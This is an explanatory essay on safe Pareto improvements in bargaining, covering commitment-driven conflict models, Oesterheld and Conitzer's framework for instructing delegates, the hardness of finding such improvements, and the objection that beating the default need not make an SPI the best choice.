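# When expected-utility maximizers would adopt safe Pareto improvements in bargaining

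## Bargaining failure, threats and the idea of a safe Pareto improvement

Bargaining fails when parties end up in a war, a strike or a lawsuit although some settlement would have been better for all of them. A safe Pareto improvement, or SPI, is a change in how the parties bargain that leaves each of them at least as well off as before, whatever strategies they started from. Typically the change makes failure less harmful rather than less likely. The idea comes from game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, and some people who work on it are thinking of AI systems that may one day negotiate on someone's behalf. A party might not choose an SPI even though everyone gains from it, and most of the difficulty is in working out when it would.

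Suppose two countries, North and South, both claim a territory worth 100 to whoever holds it. They can divide it any way they like. If they go to war, each spends 30 on fighting, and North wins the whole territory with probability 0.6, South with probability 0.4. On average, war leaves North with 60 − 30 = 30 and South with 40 − 30 = 10. Any division that gives North more than 30 and less than 90 beats war for both of them. But each country has to announce its demand before it hears the other's. North asks for 70, South asks for 50, neither backs down, and they fight.

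### The vocabulary, in one dispute

The numbers above are *payoffs*, which measure how much a party values an outcome with all losses counted. An even division gives each country a payoff of 50. One outcome is a *Pareto improvement* on another if it leaves nobody worse off and somebody better off, as an even division does compared to war. An outcome is *Pareto-efficient* if no available outcome is a Pareto improvement on it. Every complete division of the territory is efficient, including the one that gives North all 100, so an efficient outcome can be very unfair.

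*Expected utility* is the average of the possible payoffs, each weighted by the probability the party assigns to it. If North thinks war and an even division are equally likely, its expected utility is 0.5 × 30 + 0.5 × 50 = 40. A *classically rational* agent assigns such probabilities, picks the option with the highest expected utility, and assumes that its choice does not affect the choices others make at the same moment.

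A *Nash equilibrium* is a set of strategies in which no party can gain by changing only its own strategy. Demands of 70 for North and 30 for South form one. North, for example, would get less by asking for less, and would cause a war by asking for more. Demands of 50 and 50, or of 40 and 60, are also equilibria.

A *threat* is a declared intention to do harm unless the other side gives way. South might announce that it will invade unless it gets 50. This threat is weak because South, facing a firm North that wants 70, does better to accept 30 than to fight for 10. A *commitment* strengthens the threat by binding South to a course that it would later prefer to abandon. *An Essay on Bargaining* (Schelling, 1956) traces the power to commit to the cost of conceding. For example, a leader whose voters will throw her out if she retreats from 50 has committed herself fairly well. *Bargaining with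 Uncertain Commitment* (Dutta, 2011) gives the example of Anna Hazare, the Indian campaigner who demanded that parliament adopt his version of an anti-corruption bill. Nobody could be sure beforehand which way public opinion would swing, but his movement won unprecedented support, so he would have lost credibility with his supporters if he had given in. The government, which had less to lose by retreating, did so.

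### Why expected-utility maximizers fight

War can result from the players' beliefs about each other's demands. Suppose North assigns probability 0.7 to South asking for 30 and 0.3 to South asking for 50. If North asks for 50, it gets 50 for certain. If it asks for 70, its expected utility is 0.7 × 70 + 0.3 × 30 = 58, so it asks for 70. South assigns probability 0.7 to North asking for 50 and 0.3 to North asking for 70. If South asks for 30, it gets 30 for certain. If it asks for 50, its expected utility is 0.7 × 50 + 0.3 × 10 = 38, so it asks for 50. These demands lead to war, which each side had given a probability of only 0.3. Their strategies and beliefs form a *subjective equilibrium*, in which each strategy is best given its owner's beliefs, though those beliefs may be wrong.

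Thinking harder would probably not be enough for the countries to avoid this, because there are so many equilibria. Crawford (2013) points out in *Behavioural Economics*, a set of lecture slides, that in the demand game every efficient division that both sides prefer to disagreement is an equilibrium. There is also a continuum of inefficient equilibria in which the parties randomize and sometimes clash. Crawford therefore treats bargaining as essentially a coordination problem, in which the outcome depends mostly on the players' beliefs about each other. He stresses that the problem remains even when both players are fully informed about what is at stake.

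His evidence comes from experiments that Alvin Roth, Keith Murnighan and their collaborators ran in the late 1970s and early 1980s. Pairs of subjects at separate terminals divided 100 lottery tickets. Each ticket raised its holder's chance of winning a money prize, typically 5 dollars for one subject and 20 for the other. If a pair had not agreed by the deadline, both got nothing. Pairs failed to agree in 8 to 33 percent of cases. Failures were most common when both subjects knew enough to apply more than one idea of a fair split, such as equal tickets or equal expected winnings, or when it was not public knowledge who knew what. The experiments show that people can fail to agree even when the possible divisions, and everybody's preferences over them, are public knowledge. But subjects with a few dollars at stake are not ideal reasoners, so we cannot infer from these figures how often ideal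 reasoners would fail.

The other cause of war is commitment. If South could bind itself to 50 and let North see this before North chose, North would do best to ask for 50 too. Each country therefore has a reason to bind itself early, before seeing the other's move, and if both do so, neither can back down. In *Commitment Problems and Shifting Power as a Cause of Conflict*, Powell says that political scientists trace inefficient wars to informational problems and to commitment problems. In that literature, "commitment problem" usually means that a state cannot bind itself to honour a bargain once the balance of power has shifted, whereas North and South go to war because they have bound themselves to their demands.

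### Two models of rational disagreement

In simple models with complete information, rational bargainers reach agreement, according to MIT OpenCourseWare lecture notes on bargaining. One example is the model of Rubinstein and Ståhl, in which two players take turns making offers and both lose from delay. To model disagreement between rational players, economists had to let them try to commit.

Crawford (1982), in *A Theory of Disagreement in Bargaining*, was the first to do this formally. Two players simultaneously announce demands on a pie of size 1. If the demands are compatible, they divide the pie accordingly. If not, each player privately learns his cost of backing down, and then both simultaneously decide whether to stick to their demands or accept the other's offer. If both stick, both get nothing. The cost of backing down is either zero or more than the whole pie, so a player with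 the high cost always sticks. When making their demands, the players know only the probability, q, of drawing the high cost. According to Dutta, Crawford showed that disagreement can occur in equilibrium, and that when q is small every equilibrium carries some risk of it.

Commitments that rarely hold make conflict unavoidable, which seems backwards. The reason is easier to see in Dutta's variant, which differs from Crawford's model only in that, if both players back down, each gets what the other offered plus half of whatever is left over. Suppose q is 0.2 and both players plan to ask for half, but one considers asking for 0.65 instead.

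| Who draws the high cost of backing down | Probability | Payoff to the player who asks for 0.65 |
|---|---|---|
| Both players | 0.04 | 0 |
| Only the player who asks for 0.65 | 0.16 | 0.65 |
| Only the other player | 0.16 | 0.50 |
| Neither player | 0.64 | 0.575 |

The average is 0.552, which is better than a half. (The other player does back down when he can do so without penalty, because he expects 0.41 from accepting and 0.40 from sticking.) Asking for more carries little risk, since a player who turns out not to be bound can retreat to the half he would have had anyway, and he loses only in the rare case in which both are bound. So the compatible demands of a half each are not an equilibrium. Dutta proves more generally, for his variant, that whenever q is below one half, every equilibrium has a positive probability of disagreement, and that for any q strictly between 0 and 1 there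 is an equilibrium in which the players disagree with probability q².

Crawford's players do not know each other's costs. In *Disagreement and Authority*, Ellingsen and Miettinen (2007) found that negotiators can fail to agree even when the size of the surplus and the rationality of both sides are common knowledge. In their model, each side can bind itself irrevocably at a small cost. The model has two pure-strategy equilibria, and in each, one party takes everything. In the only symmetric equilibrium, the parties disagree with high probability.

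A version with two choices shows where the high probability comes from. Each side either commits to taking the whole pie, worth 1, or stays flexible. Committing reduces a side's payoff by 0.01, and two flexible sides split the pie evenly. Against a flexible opponent, committing yields 0.99 and staying flexible yields 0.5. Against a committed opponent, committing yields −0.01 and staying flexible yields 0. In the symmetric equilibrium, each side commits 98 percent of the time, which leaves the other indifferent between the two choices. Both sides therefore commit, and the pie is lost, in about 96 percent of cases. This probability rises as the 0.01 deduction for committing gets smaller.

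Ellingsen and Miettinen (2008) let commitments fail at random, and it is then no longer an equilibrium for one side to commit while the other stays flexible. Suppose an attempt to commit holds with probability 0.8, and ignore its cost. If the other side stays flexible, trying to commit has an expected payoff of 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.9, against 0.5 for staying flexible. If the other side also tries, there is a 0.16 chance that only one's own commitment holds and a 0.04 chance that neither does, so trying has an expected payoff of 0.16 + 0.02 = 0.18, against 0.10 for staying flexible. Trying is therefore better whatever the other side does. As in the Prisoner's Dilemma, both sides follow their best replies and end up worse off. They lose the pie with probability 0.64, and each expects 0.18 instead of the 0.5 they would get if both stayed flexible.

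The conflict in these results depends a good deal on how commitment works. Ellingsen and Miettinen fix the probability that a commitment holds, regardless of how much the bargainer demands. Dutta objects that a bargainer has to choose to stick to a commitment, and that a greedy demand strengthens the opponent's commitment by leaving the opponent less reason to give in. In his model, the cost of backing down can take any value in a continuous range, and both players observe the actual costs almost exactly before deciding whether to concede. If both face the same uncertain cost, they never disagree in equilibrium. If their costs are independent, disagreement still vanishes provided that high costs are at least as likely as under a uniform distribution. Miettinen and Perea also qualify the 2008 result in *Commitment in Alternating Offers Bargaining*, where mutual aggressive commitment may be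 unavoidable if the parties can attempt it only before negotiations begin and cannot be sure of success. In Dutta's later model, in *Bargaining as a Struggle Between Competing Attempts at Commitment*, bargainers who are familiar with each other agree at once, although other equilibria involve delay.

With more than two parties, the voting rule matters. In *Commitment and Conflict in Multilateral Bargaining*, Miettinen and Vanberg let each player declare a minimum share and reject any proposal that gives him less. An inefficient equilibrium always exists if agreement must be unanimous, as it must be between two parties, while under any majority rule every equilibrium is efficient.

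So rational parties do not have to fight, but some ways of making commitments give them reason to risk it. DiGiovanni's *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda*, written for the Center on Long-Term Risk, describes a case with the same structure. Two AI systems can each lock a successor into demanding 60 percent of some resource. Because neither can immediately verify what the other has done, both may lock in 60 percent before either sees the clash. Each could add an escape clause that drops its demand if the other has made an incompatible one. But each may fear that an opponent who knows about the clause would have good reason to make an incompatible demand.

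### What makes an improvement safe

North and South could avoid war by agreeing on an even split, which is a Pareto improvement on war but not on every outcome that bargaining might have produced. If they had kept bargaining, South might have asked for 30 and left North with 70, so North may be giving up 20 by agreeing to an even split. Before the countries can settle on any particular division, they have to agree on who deserves what, which is what they were fighting about.

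An SPI avoids this by leaving the demands alone and changing what follows from them. DiGiovanni gives the general definition. Let **p** be the list of strategies that the parties will use, one for each party, and let *u*ᵢ(**p**) be the payoff to party *i* when they use them. Let *f* be a transformation that turns any such list into another. Then *f* is an SPI with respect to a set *P* of strategy lists if

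*u*ᵢ(*f*(**p**)) ≥ *u*ᵢ(**p**) for every party *i* and every **p** in *P*.

A transformation that changes nothing also meets this condition, so definitions usually add that at least one party does strictly better for at least one **p**. DiGiovanni treats the strategies as programs, meaning commitments that can depend on the other side's commitments. The original definition, from *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021), is about the instructions that people give to representatives who bargain for them. It requires the new instructions to do at least as well as the old ones "with certainty". In both versions, "safe" means that nobody does worse under any of the strategies in the set, so nobody has to estimate which strategies are likely.

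For North and South, the transformation can replace war with a lottery. They bargain exactly as they would have done, and any compatible pair of demands takes effect as before. If the demands clash, they draw lots, with a probability of 0.6 that North gets the whole territory and 0.4 that South does. These are the same odds as in the war, but each side saves the 30 it would have lost by fighting.

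| Demands (North, South) | Payoffs if a clash means war | Payoffs if a clash means a lottery |
|---|---|---|
| 70, 30 | 70, 30 | 70, 30 |
| 50, 50 | 50, 50 | 50, 50 |
| 40, 60 | 40, 60 | 40, 60 |
| 70, 50 | 30, 10 | 60, 40 |

Neither country does worse in any row, and both do better in the last. The same holds for the pairs of demands left out of the table, since each pair is either compatible, and so unaffected, or leads to the lottery instead of war. But a lottery with different odds might not be an SPI. If North got the territory with probability 0.95, South would be left with 5, which is less than the 10 it gets from war.

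The example depends on two assumptions. First, both countries must be able to commit to the result, because the loser of the draw has to hand over the territory while it still has an army. Second, they need a number for the odds, though they do not have to agree on it perfectly. If each overrates its army, with North putting its chance of victory at 0.8 and South putting its own at 0.6, they expect 50 and 30 from war, and a lottery at the original odds still gives them 60 and 40. If each is nearly certain of winning, no lottery will satisfy both.

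DiGiovanni gives a similar example, in which the parties bargain as they otherwise would and, if bargaining fails, honour the result of a simulated war. He mentions single combat and counting coup (the custom among Plains peoples of winning honour by touching an enemy) as historical precedents, though he acknowledges that the analogies are imperfect. Another kind of SPI gives a party a surrogate goal, a new aversion meant to draw threats away from what it really cares about.

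### Better off, willing, and best

The table supports only one of three claims that are easy to confuse. It does not show that North and South would be foolish to refuse the lottery.

It supports a claim about outcomes *ex post*, meaning once both sides' strategies are known. For any given pair of demands, both countries do at least as well with the lottery as without it. This is what it means for the lottery to be an SPI with respect to those demands.

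Whether North prefers to adopt the lottery *ex ante*, before it knows what South will do, is a separate question, because South's demand may depend on whether the lottery is in place. Suppose South is sure that North will demand 70. If a clash leads to war, South demands 30, since war would give it only 10. If a clash leads to the lottery, South can demand 50, provoke a clash and expect 40. North's payoff then falls from 70 to 60. Every row of the table is still correct, but North loses because South's new demand moves them from the first row to the last. If North could keep South's demand at 30 by refusing the lottery, a classically rational North would refuse. A central open question about SPIs, according to DiGiovanni, is when each party prefers *ex ante* to implement a transformation that is better for everyone *ex post*.

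North may prefer the lottery to its old strategy and still have a better option than either. For example, North might believe that South would give in to a public ultimatum for 85, since that leaves South 15 and war leaves it 10. North would then rather issue the ultimatum than ask for 70 with the lottery as a fallback. DiGiovanni credits this objection to Oesterheld, who asks why parties should use the improved version of their default strategies when they could use something other than either. Showing that the lottery is North's best option would require comparing it with everything else North could do, and the definition of an SPI doesn't include that comparison.

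Provided the demands stay the same, the lottery is worth 30 to each country if they clash and nothing otherwise, so its expected value to a country is 30 times the probability that the country assigns to a clash. That is 9 at the probability of 0.3 that each country assigned in the earlier example, and about 19 at the probability of 0.64 in the case of the failing commitments. The lottery has no value to a country that is certain of reaching an efficient equilibrium, as the bargainers in Rubinstein's model can be, so such a country has a reason not to set it up if doing so takes any money or effort.

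## Instructing delegates without assigning probabilities

The value of the lottery to North depended on how likely North thought a clash was. Oesterheld and Conitzer introduced SPIs for parties who cannot assign a probability to a clash. These parties leave the bargaining to delegates whose judgment they trust more than their own, without knowing what the delegates will do. Oesterheld and Conitzer ask whether such parties can change the delegates' instructions and be certain that nobody ends up worse off.

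A *principal* is the party with something at stake, and its delegate may be a human under contract or a piece of software. By default, a principal tells its delegate to play the base game as well as it can. It can also forbid some strategies and give the delegate different payoffs to pursue, for instance by paying it according to a different table. The instructions are public and binding. The delegates then choose simultaneously, and they cannot make commitments of their own or delegate further. They also have no interests of their own, whereas most economic work on principals and agents deals with agents who want something different from the principal.

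### The Demand Game

Two countries, Aliceland and Bobbesia, want the same desert, in which geologists have just found oil. Each parliament appoints a commission to decide what to do. The commission can send the army to demand the desert (DM), or give up the desert and keep the army at home for defence (RM). It can also do without an army, and then either send the country's leader to demand the desert (DL) or give it up (RL). Oesterheld and Conitzer assign these payoffs, with Aliceland's first in each cell:

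| Aliceland's choice | Bobbesia: DM | Bobbesia: RM | Bobbesia: DL | Bobbesia: RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DM (army demands) | −3, −3 | 2, 0 | 5, −5 | 5, −5 |
| RM (army stays home) | 0, 2 | 1, 1 | 5, −5 | 5, −5 |
| DL (leader demands) | −5, 5 | −5, 5 | 1, 1 | 2, 0 |
| RL (no army, no demand) | −5, 5 | −5, 5 | 0, 2 | 1, 1 |

(In the 2021 conference version, Oesterheld and Conitzer put the payoffs from war at −5 each, which makes no difference to the argument.)

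An armed country can invade an unarmed one, so a country does better with an army whatever the other does. For Aliceland, DM yields −3, 2, 5 and 5 across the table, while DL yields −5, −5, 1 and 2. DM *strictly dominates* DL, meaning that it does better against every choice the other side could make. Both military strategies strictly dominate both unarmed ones, so neither commission will disarm.

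That leaves the four outcomes in the top left corner. There, each commission wants to demand the desert if the other will give way, and to give way if the other will demand it. In one equilibrium Aliceland gets the desert, in another Bobbesia does, and nothing in the table favours either equilibrium. If each commission tries for the equilibrium it prefers, both demand the desert and they go to war.

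Now suppose both parliaments forbid their commissions to raise an army, and reward them according to this table:

| Aliceland's choice | Bobbesia: DL | Bobbesia: RL |
|---|---|---|
| DL | −3, −3 | 2, 0 |
| RL | 0, 2 | 1, 1 |

Only the top left entry differs from what the countries get. When two leaders both demand the desert, no war follows and each country gets 1, but the commissions lose as much as they would have in a war. For the commissions, this is the old game with new names for the strategies, so they should play it as they would have played the old one, sending two leaders if they would have sent two armies.

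| Under the default instructions | Countries' payoffs | Under the new instructions | Countries' payoffs |
|---|---|---|---|
| DM, DM | −3, −3 | DL, DL | 1, 1 |
| DM, RM | 2, 0 | DL, RL | 2, 0 |
| RM, DM | 0, 2 | RL, DL | 0, 2 |
| RM, RM | 1, 1 | RL, RL | 1, 1 |

Neither country loses in any row, and both gain 4 in the first. The parliaments can see this without knowing which row applies.

The false payoff is essential. Suppose the parliaments banned armies but let the commissions pursue the true payoffs. DL would then strictly dominate RL, since it yields 1 instead of 0 against a demand and 2 instead of 1 against no demand. Both commissions would send their leaders, and each country would get 1. This outcome is peaceful and efficient, but a country that would have won the desert under the default instructions would get 1 less. The penalty in the false payoff gives the commissions the same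 reason to back down as war did, so the same country backs down as under the default instructions.

The new instructions also have to be conditional. If Bobbesia disarmed regardless of what Aliceland did, Aliceland could send its army and get 5. So each parliament tells its commission to play the altered game if the other parliament has given matching instructions, and to send the army to demand the desert if it has not. A parliament that departs from this arrangement faces an army and can get at most 0, by giving way. Since it never gets less than 0 under the arrangement, it cannot gain by departing, whatever the parliaments believe about their commissions.

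Oesterheld and Conitzer prove a general version of this for program games, in which each principal submits a program that can read the others' programs before it acts. Every SPI is the result of some equilibrium of such a game, provided that each principal's expected payoff under the default is at least the minimum that the others could hold it to. This is only a weak point in favour of SPIs, because many other outcomes are also equilibrium results. Moshe Tennenholtz proved in 2004 that any feasible payoffs at or above that minimum are the result of some equilibrium in programs.

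### What the parliaments must assume about their delegates

The argument rests on two assumptions. The first, which may be called the deletion assumption, is that delegates never play a strictly dominated strategy, and that deleting such a strategy from the game does not change what they play. The other is an assumption of like play: once no strictly dominated strategies are left, delegates play games of the same structure in the same way. Two games have the same structure, or are *isomorphic*, if renaming the strategies and rescaling each player's payoffs turns one into the other. In symbols, there must be a renaming Φ and constants λᵢ > 0 and cᵢ such that

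*u*ᵢ(**a**) = λᵢ *u*′ᵢ(Φ(**a**)) + cᵢ for every player *i* and every outcome **a**.

In the Demand Game only the names change, so every λᵢ is 1 and every cᵢ is 0.

The deletion assumption is standard in game theory, but it depends on the delegates being unable to make commitments. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, defecting strictly dominates cooperating, yet two delegates who could each commit to cooperating if the other did might well both cooperate. The assumption may also fail if the delegates play repeatedly. The principals also can't safely extend it to strategies that are never better than some alternative and only sometimes worse. In some games, deleting such strategies in one order leaves only one outcome, and deleting them in another order leaves only a different one, so the principals would have to conclude that neither outcome occurs.

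The assumption that delegates play matching games alike is easier to doubt. A minor difficulty is that some games match each other in more than one way. Rock–Paper–Scissors matches itself if Rock becomes Paper, Paper becomes Scissors and Scissors becomes Rock, but this doesn't imply that a delegate who plays Rock also plays Paper. Oesterheld and Conitzer therefore assume only that play follows one of the possible matchings. They show that if one matching leaves everybody at least as well off, every matching does.

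The more serious difficulty is that names can affect play. Schelling observed that people often coordinate on a *focal point*, an option that stands out because of its label or context. Oesterheld and Conitzer answer that any context that affects play belongs in the description of the game. If so, two games with different contexts no longer have the same structure, and the assumption does not apply. In the Demand Game, the context changes from soldiers to politicians. A human commission might be more willing to risk a docked fee than a war, even if its contract treats them as equally bad. If both commissions became bolder as a result, a country that would have had the desert to itself, for a payoff of 2, might get only 1.

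The two assumptions are at least consistent with each other. To show this, Oesterheld and Conitzer imagine that each delegate owns an infinitely long book, with a page listing a recommended strategy for every possible game structure. The delegate deletes the strictly dominated strategies, finds the page for the game that remains, and plays the strategy listed there. Different delegates may own different books, so they can still clash. The recommendations need not be clever, as long as each delegate uses the same page for the game with armies as for the game with leaders.

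### Proving and finding an improvement

These assumptions relate the play of one game to the play of another. Let Π(Γ) be the outcome that the delegates reach in a game Γ, which the principals do not know. An *outcome correspondence* from Γ to another game Γ′ is a rule Φ that maps each outcome of Γ to the set of outcomes that might then occur in Γ′. Oesterheld and Conitzer write Γ ∼Φ Γ′ if Π(Γ′) is certain to be in Φ(Π(Γ)). A principal can believe that two games correspond in this way without having any idea how the delegates will play either of them.

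The proof for the Demand Game is a chain of two correspondences. Let Γ be the full game, Γ′ the game with only DM and RM, and Γˢ the altered game with DL and RL.

1. By the deletion assumption, Γ corresponds to Γ′. Each of the four military outcomes goes to itself, and the other twelve go to the empty set, which means that they never occur.
2. By like play, Γ′ corresponds to Γˢ, with DM going to DL and RM to RL.
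3. Correspondences can be chained, so Γ corresponds to Γˢ.
4. Measured by the countries' true payoffs, every outcome that can occur in Γ goes to one that is at least as good for both.

Oesterheld and Conitzer prove that an altered game is an SPI exactly when there is a correspondence with the property in step 4. So to find an SPI, the principals have to find such a correspondence.

Deciding whether a game has a non-trivial SPI that follows from the two assumptions is *NP-complete*, even with only two players. A proposed answer is quick to check, but no known method finds one quickly in every large game. The principals have to map the reduced game back into the original one so that every outcome corresponds to one that is at least as good for everybody, which is much like looking for a small network inside a larger one. The difficulty depends on how many strategies are left after deletion.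 In the Demand Game, each commission has two left, and there are 12 ways to map them onto its original four, so there are only 144 combinations to check. A game with thirty strategies left on each side would have far too many to check one by one.

The search becomes easy if the delegates can coordinate more closely. The principals can have them play a mock version of the game with meaningless moves, and specify which real outcome, or lottery over real outcomes, will follow from each result. North and South did something similar when they bargained as usual and drew lots after a clash. In this setting, under the assumption of like play, a strict SPI exists whenever the delegates might reach an inefficient outcome, and a computer can quickly check whether they might. But the delegates must observe each other's mock moves and carry out a joint plan. The mock version also might not leave the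 payoffs of the real outcomes unchanged, as this approach requires. Oesterheld and Conitzer give the example of Chicken, in which two drivers head towards each other and the one who swerves loses face. The winner is admired for having taken a real risk, so winning could be worth less if a mock game decided the outcome.

Oesterheld and Conitzer (2025), in *Choosing What Game to Play without Selecting Equilibria*, study the reasoning without assuming any particular way of altering a game. A single principal chooses which of several games other people will play. The principal may care about one of the players, all of them or only its own profit, so the paper studies *safe improvements* in general. An SPI is the special case in which every player must benefit. One example has three versions of Chicken. The first includes a strictly dominated strategy, the second removes that strategy, and the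 third is the second with every payoff *x* replaced by 2*x* + 4. Chaining the correspondences between these games shows that both players do better in the third than in the first, so a principal who wants them to do well should pick the third, even if it has no idea who will swerve.

The paper models such problems as *binary constraint structures*. Each structure consists of a list of games, the possible outcomes of each game, and constraints on which outcomes of one game can occur with which outcomes of another. An assignment gives every game an outcome, and it is satisfying if it breaks no constraint. So each satisfying assignment is one way the players might behave across all the games, given what the principal believes about them. One game is a safe improvement on another if, in every satisfying assignment, the principal finds its outcome at least as good as the other game's outcome.

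Chaining constraints does not always reveal everything that follows from them. Suppose four games have the same three possible outcomes, and the constraints require each game to have a different outcome. Four games cannot satisfy these constraints, but any three of them can, so combining the constraints a few games at a time never exposes the contradiction. When any constraints are allowed, deciding whether one game is a safe improvement on another is *co-NP-complete*. A single counterexample refutes a false claim of safe improvement, but no known method quickly confirms every true one.

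The gaps disappear if the constraints are *max-closed*, meaning that each game's outcomes can be ranked so that whenever a constraint allows the pairs (x₁, y₁) and (x₂, y₂), it also allows the pair formed by the higher-ranked *x* and the higher-ranked *y*. The ranking need not reflect anyone's preferences. Chaining and intersecting max-closed constraints finds every safe improvement in time polynomial in the size of the problem. The deletion and like-play assumptions always produce max-closed constraints, so if a principal who relies on them cannot derive an improvement from a given list of games, the list doesn't contain one.

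Oesterheld and Conitzer show that this also holds for a new assumption about games in which both players can take a risky action for a high joint payoff or a cautious one for a lower joint payoff. The assumption is that if a change in the payoffs only makes the risky action more attractive, players who would have chosen it before will still choose it. Players who would have been cautious before the change might do either, so the correspondence runs in only one direction.

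This is consistent with the earlier hardness result because the fast method works through a written list of games, while the parliaments are searching among all the games they could create by altering strategies and payoffs, which are far too many to list. The 2025 paper strengthens the earlier result by showing that the problem stays NP-complete whatever rules of inference the principals use.

### When only one principal changes its instructions

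The arrangement between Aliceland and Bobbesia requires both to bind their delegates. In some games, one principal can produce an SPI alone, which Oesterheld and Conitzer call a *unilateral* SPI. In their Temptation Game, Player 1 decides whether to steal from a shared resource, and Player 2 decides whether to guard it. Stealing strictly dominates refraining, so Player 2 guards the resource, and the payoffs are 1 and 2. Player 1 needs only an ordinary commitment to improve both payoffs. If she orders her delegate to refrain, Player 2 does best to leave the resource unguarded, and both get 4.

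A more complicated version shows why the delegate's payoffs may have to change too. Each player now has a robot that also chooses between two projects. Player 1 prefers Project 1 and Player 2 prefers Project 2, but both robots are more effective if they work on the same one. By default, Robot 1 steals and Robot 2 guards the resource. Player 1 gets 4 if both robots work on Project 1, 2 if both work on Project 2, and 1 if they split up. If she forbids her robot to steal, Robot 2 has no reason to guard the resource, and both players can avoid the losses from conflict. But her true payoffs from the two projects are now in different proportions, and Player 2 might fear that the robots are now more likely to settle on Project 1. So she also tells her robot to keep valuing the results at 4, 2 and 1. Player 2's payoffs each rise by exactly 1, which leaves their structure unchanged, so he does not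 have to alter his robot's instructions. He could even do without a robot and choose for himself after seeing her robot's instructions.

Unilateral SPIs therefore require less commitment power but are harder to find. The other player's payoffs must have the right structure after the alteration, even though the principal making it cannot change them.

One objection is that if only Player 1 can commit, she could simply order her robot to refrain from stealing and work on Project 1. If Player 2's robot makes its best reply, Player 1 gets her preferred project for certain. Oesterheld and Conitzer accept this analysis in many cases, but they think a player must often allow for a hostile response to an unfair commitment. Their evidence is the Ultimatum Game, in which one player proposes a division of some money, and neither gets anything if the other rejects it. In the standard analysis, the responder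 accepts almost nothing, but in experiments people often end up with an equal split. Responders may reject low offers out of anger or a sense of fairness, or because they want a reputation for resisting coercion. This evidence shows that retaliation is a real possibility, at least among humans. But Player 1 still has to judge how probable it is in her particular case, and if she thinks it unlikely enough, she will do better to order Project 1.

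### What a principal with probabilities could do

Oesterheld and Conitzer assume *Knightian uncertainty*, named after Frank Knight, who distinguished risks that people can put odds on from uncertainties that they can't. Oesterheld and Conitzer make this assumption for two reasons. Principals delegate because they are unable or unwilling to analyse the game properly themselves, and there is no generally accepted method for predicting which of several equilibria the players will choose. In the 2025 paper, Oesterheld and Conitzer call this prediction problem "unsolved and probably unsolvable".

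The Demand Game is symmetric, so one could object that the parliaments should expect its only symmetric equilibrium, in which each commission has a 1/4 probability of sending the army to demand the desert and war has a probability of 1/16. Oesterheld and Conitzer reply that they chose a symmetric game only for simplicity. If a principal has no probabilities, they say, the only widely accepted reason to prefer one option to another is that it does at least as well under every possible account of how the delegates think and better under at least one, as the altered game does.

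A principal who does have probabilities, and is certain of the two assumptions about delegates, should therefore also expect at least as much from an SPI as from the default, whatever those probabilities are. If she is not certain, she has to weigh the risk. Suppose Aliceland puts the probability of war at 1/16 and believes there is an independent probability ε that the commissions will play the altered game differently from the original. Aliceland gains 4 when the altered game replaces a war. When the commissions play differently, Aliceland loses at most 2, because it gets at most 2 by default and at least 0 in the altered game. So the altered game beats the default if 4 × (1 − ε)/16 is greater than 2ε, which holds for any ε below 1/9.

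But Oesterheld and Conitzer point out that principals who can assign probabilities could calculate what each expects from the default, then commit their delegates to an efficient outcome, or a lottery over efficient outcomes, that gives both more. In the symmetric equilibrium of the Demand Game, each country expects 0.75 from the default. Ordering both commissions to keep their armies at home (RM, RM) would give each country 1 for certain. The SPI also gives each country 1 in expectation, so it has no advantage over this simpler deal.

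The SPI does have an advantage over a fixed outcome or a lottery with agreed odds if the parliaments disagree about how the commissions will fare. Suppose each parliament thinks its own commission will win the desert with probability 0.9 and that war will follow with probability 0.1. Each then expects 0.9 × 2 − 0.1 × 3 = 1.5 from the default. No fixed outcome or agreed lottery can give both more than that, because the two countries' payoffs never add up to more than 2. But by its own estimate, each expects 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 1 = 1.9 from the SPI. The parliaments can therefore agree to the SPI without settling who is right about the commissions.

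In other games, principals who insist on safety give up expected utility. Oesterheld and Conitzer describe one in which the delegates may reach an outcome worth 4 to one principal and nothing to the other, or the reverse. A third outcome, which the delegates would never choose on their own, is worth 3 to each. If the first two outcomes each have probability 1/2, the default has an expected value of 2 for each principal, so both would gain in expectation by instructing their delegates to choose the third outcome. No SPI can match it, because the principal who would have received 4 would get less, which an SPI rules out. Two principals who agreed on these probabilities and wanted to maximize expected utility would give up the guarantee of safety and choose the third outcome.

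## Why beating the default does not make an SPI the best choice

In that last game, principals with probabilities would choose an outcome that no SPI could match. Oesterheld generalized this kind of case into an objection to his own idea in a post called *A gap in the theoretical justification for surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*. He argued that a party needs a reason to prefer the improved default to every other strategy it could use, not only to the unimproved default. DiGiovanni calls this objection the justification gap. The better option in the last game required both principals to agree, but a party may also be able to beat an SPI by acting alone, at the other's expense.

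### A third instruction

In an invented example, a firm sends a lawyer to settle a patent dispute with a rival. By default, the lawyer bargains as she thinks best. The firm thinks she has a 0.8 probability of getting a settlement worth 3 to the firm. If she fails, the dispute goes to trial, which leaves the firm with −2.

Under the SPI, both firms agree to replace the trial with a cheap arbitration that each has the same chance of winning. They still penalize their lawyers as heavily for failing to settle as if the case had gone to trial, so the lawyers bargain as before. Arbitration leaves the firm with 1. But the firm could instead order its lawyer to insist on a settlement worth 5 and go to trial if she doesn't get it. The firm thinks the rival would give in with probability 0.7.

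| Instruction to the lawyer | Payoff from a settlement | Probability of a settlement | Payoff without a settlement | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default: bargain freely, with a trial as the fallback | 3 | 0.8 | −2 | 2.0 |
| SPI: bargain freely, with arbitration as the fallback | 3 | 0.8 | 1 | 2.6 |
| Insist on 5, with a trial as the fallback | 5 | 0.7 | −2 | 2.9 |

A firm that maximizes expected utility will insist on 5. The SPI is still better than the default whether or not the lawyers settle, but the firm has no reason to compare it only with the default. Insisting on 5 beats the SPI only if the firm believes its rival will give in with a probability above about 0.66. At a probability of 0.6, the firm would expect 2.2 from insisting and would prefer the SPI.

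If the default were the firm's best strategy without arbitration, an improvement on it would also beat every other strategy without arbitration. But Oesterheld and Conitzer do not claim that their default is the best a principal can do. Unlike its delegate, a principal can make commitments, so it may do better by taking some of the decision away from the delegate.

DiGiovanni traces the gap to which strategies an SPI has to improve on. In Oesterheld and Conitzer's framework, an original strategy consists of Π, the way the delegates would play any game, and Γ, the game the principals actually face. An SPI replaces Γ with an altered game Γˢ, which has to do at least as well as Γ for every Π that satisfies the assumptions about delegates. The guarantee therefore covers many kinds of delegate, but it compares Γˢ with only one original game. The principals could also have told their delegates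 to play some other game Γ*, and nothing guarantees that everyone does better in Γˢ than in Γ*.

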